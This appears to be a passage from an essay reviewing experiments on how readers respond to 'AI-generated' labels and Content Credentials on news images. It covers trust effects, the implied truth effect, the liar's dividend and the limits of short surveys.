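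Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary reading by showing 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-made picture. Some of the photographs had a credit and some of the AI pictures had a label. Afterwards people remembered poorly where the picture had come from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-made. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. Among people who believed they had seen an AI picture, interest in the outlet's newsletter was about ten percentage points lower and opinions of the outlet were worse, even when the picture was a real photograph.

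The researchers could randomly assign pictures and labels, but not beliefs. Readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photograph, so the ten-point drop may overstate the effect of the suspicion itself. The poor recall is harder to attribute to prior dislike.

Labels that show more information also raise trust more. Trattner and colleagues showed 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of news articles from outlets in their own country. Some previews had no label, some had only the Content Credentials logo, and others added the source and date or a full panel with the editing history. On a seven-point scale, the logo alone raised trust in the outlet by 0.13 points, the source details by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. In the United States, the logo alone did not raise trust. A platform that shows only a small symbol may lose most of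 the benefit.

### Does "signed" come to mean "true"?

The half-point gain from a full panel in Trattner's study is respectable. Before any label, people rated the less trusted outlets about one point below the more trusted ones, so the panel closed about half that gap. The study measured how much people trusted the pictures and outlets, and it used only genuine photographs, so it cannot show whether the label helps anyone tell real images from fakes. Adobe Research nevertheless cites it as evidence that Content Credentials help people determine whether an image is trustworthy.

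The researchers also made up details they could not find about a photograph, and they used the same placeholder text for every editing history. Trust still rose. Viewers could not check these details and apparently responded to the amount of information they saw, which a dishonest signer could match.

One test item in Feng's experiment was close to a signed photograph with a false caption. It paired an authentic photograph of a meteor passing over a volcano with the claim that the meteor had fallen in. When people could see provenance information, their trust in the unedited lifestyle pictures and their belief in the accompanying claims each rose by about 0.2 points. These pictures very probably included the meteor photograph. On average, though, people's answers came no closer to the truth. The most likely explanation is that belief in false claims rose along with belief in true ones. Feng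 and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a provenance record with the credibility of the picture. One participant liked how the icon changed colour to show "a problem with the image", but the change indicated a problem with the record.

The prediction that people take a mark of origin as a sign of truth therefore has some support, though from one small set of pictures. FORRT, an organisation that promotes replication, lists Trattner's study as one to repeat, partly because the effects it found may depend on how well participants understand what C2PA can establish.

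### When "AI-generated" comes to mean "false"

People can make the opposite mistake with labels on AI media. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After an unrelated task, people rated how much they believed what the image implied.

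Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.25 would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by only 0.14, while "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The plain label barely changed whether people said they would share the post.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief looked like an improvement. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested true claims as well. They asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired true and false claims with human-made and AI-made pictures. Labels on AI pictures again reduced belief in false claims, but they also made people doubt true ones. A charity that labelled an AI drawing in an accurate report would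 therefore make readers more likely to doubt the report.

Labels on text have had mixed effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,861 people in Britain thought a news article less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that 1,601 Americans found an AI-written argument about public policy equally persuasive whether the label credited an AI model, a human expert or nobody. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, adds that the messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points and that most participants believed the labels. Readers who are told that a machine wrote an argument can probably still weigh the argument, but they have to take a news report on trust.

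The Debrief describes another study, of more than 400 people, that does not fit this explanation. In it, an AI label on science posts could make misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so. One guess is that some readers think machines are more objective than people on scientific questions.

### What labels do to the pictures without them

If a platform labels some fakes, viewers may assume it has checked everything else. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this "implied truth effect" in 2020 when they tested fact-checkers' warnings on headlines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

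In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan looked for the same effect with AI pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered images. One group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, a second group saw "Misleading" on three of them, and a third saw no labels. Everyone judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

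Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. This rise was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled fakes, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. If that pattern is right, much of the side effect was useful, because people became more willing to believe genuine news.

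A rough calculation shows when the side effect would outweigh the benefit. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in a fake by about 0.09, and exposure to labels raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.019. If a platform labels a share *c* of its fakes, average belief in all its fakes changes by

−0.09*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*).

This is zero when *c* is about 17%. With the smaller rise found for unlabelled fakes alone (0.011), it is zero at about 11%. Instagram labelled 14% of the AI posts in Indicator's test of March 2026, so its labels may have done almost nothing to reduce belief in fakes overall. At LinkedIn's rate of 67%, the same figures give a clear reduction of about 0.05. But the side effect may be weaker where labels are rare, because people who seldom see labels have less reason to notice a missing one.

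More worryingly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. An old photograph of a real flood with today's date would correctly get no AI label, but viewers might take the missing label as a sign that the story was true. Better detection of AI images would not help, because the photograph is real.

The surrounding items can also change how people read a label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought the set mixed human and AI profiles. Feng's participants similarly trusted pictures with normal records slightly more, by 0.08 points, when other pictures in the feed had defective records.

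### Can liars dismiss real evidence?

In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets when the existence of fakes lets them claim that genuine evidence is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this idea in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read about or watched a short video of a real scandal in which a former politician had made an embarrassing or insensitive remark. Some then read an invented reply from the politician. In one version, the politician dismissed the story as misinformation and said that people could no longer know what was true. In another, the politician blamed opponents for spreading it.

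When the report was written, the first reply raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the second raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. When the report was a video, three of four comparisons showed no benefit. In the fourth, from November 2022, just after the midterm elections, the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

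The claims were at least as effective as a plain denial, which politicians used long before deepfakes, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on public awareness of fakes. The researchers had expected the replies to reduce people's general trust in the media, but they did not.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a large effect with video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine that it came with a claim that the politician was drunk. People who then read that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read an apology, and were more inclined to think that somebody had manipulated the video.

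The comparison makes the effect look bigger than it is, because an apology confirms the accusation and some of the 1.22 points must reflect the damage done by confessing. In the researchers' own analysis, only 0.20 points came through the belief that the video was fake. Schiff's participants also recognised some of the politicians' videos, whereas Germans were unlikely to know these two. The false claim may work best when viewers have no other information about the video. Video fakes have also become much more convincing since both studies collected their data.

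Neither study included a signed video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models the effect of signatures mathematically, treating a denial as exactly as believable as the recording is likely to be fake. A valid signature reduces that likelihood to zero. But as signing spreads, a politician can more easily deny a genuine unsigned recording, such as one a bystander made on an old phone. The model assumes that viewers revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and that nobody can forge or misuse a signature. The Nikon pug and Feng's results cast doubt on both assumptions.

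### What a fifteen-minute survey leaves out

Feng's participants took about fifteen minutes and Pawelczyk's about ten, which was too little time to learn from experience that a label was unreliable, or to stop noticing it. People learned to read the browser padlock over years, mostly wrongly, and a single session could not have shown that. Asking people whether a picture is true also makes them think about its truth, which they may not do while scrolling.

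Many of the experiments deliberately removed the source. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names, and Schiff and colleagues cropped the news banners from their videos. This isolates the effect of a label or a denial but removes the clue that readers may use most. Trattner and colleagues kept the real outlets and found that regular readers of an outlet already thought its pictures more credible, and that labels helped slightly more with them than with other readers. Earlier BBC research had suggested that labels helped more with people who didn't regularly use the outlet. Neither could follow the same readers long enough to see whether they would trust a newspaper more or less after it had signed its pictures for years and sometimes been wrong.

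The findings may also go out of date. In February 2021, 22% of Schiff's participants had never heard of software that makes fake video, compared with 8% of a similar group in November 2022. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) proposes following one file from its creation to a real dispute, giving each person who judges it only the evidence they would normally have. Such a test would include lost records and cancelled certificates as well as labels, and would measure whether people reached the right decision.

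No controlled experiment compared what early modern readers believed about a book with a privilege and the same book without one. The officials' denials suggest that some readers took a privilege for approval, but they don't show how many did. The modern results make this inference more plausible, but Instagram users in 2025 may not be a good guide to how people chose a Bible in 1640.
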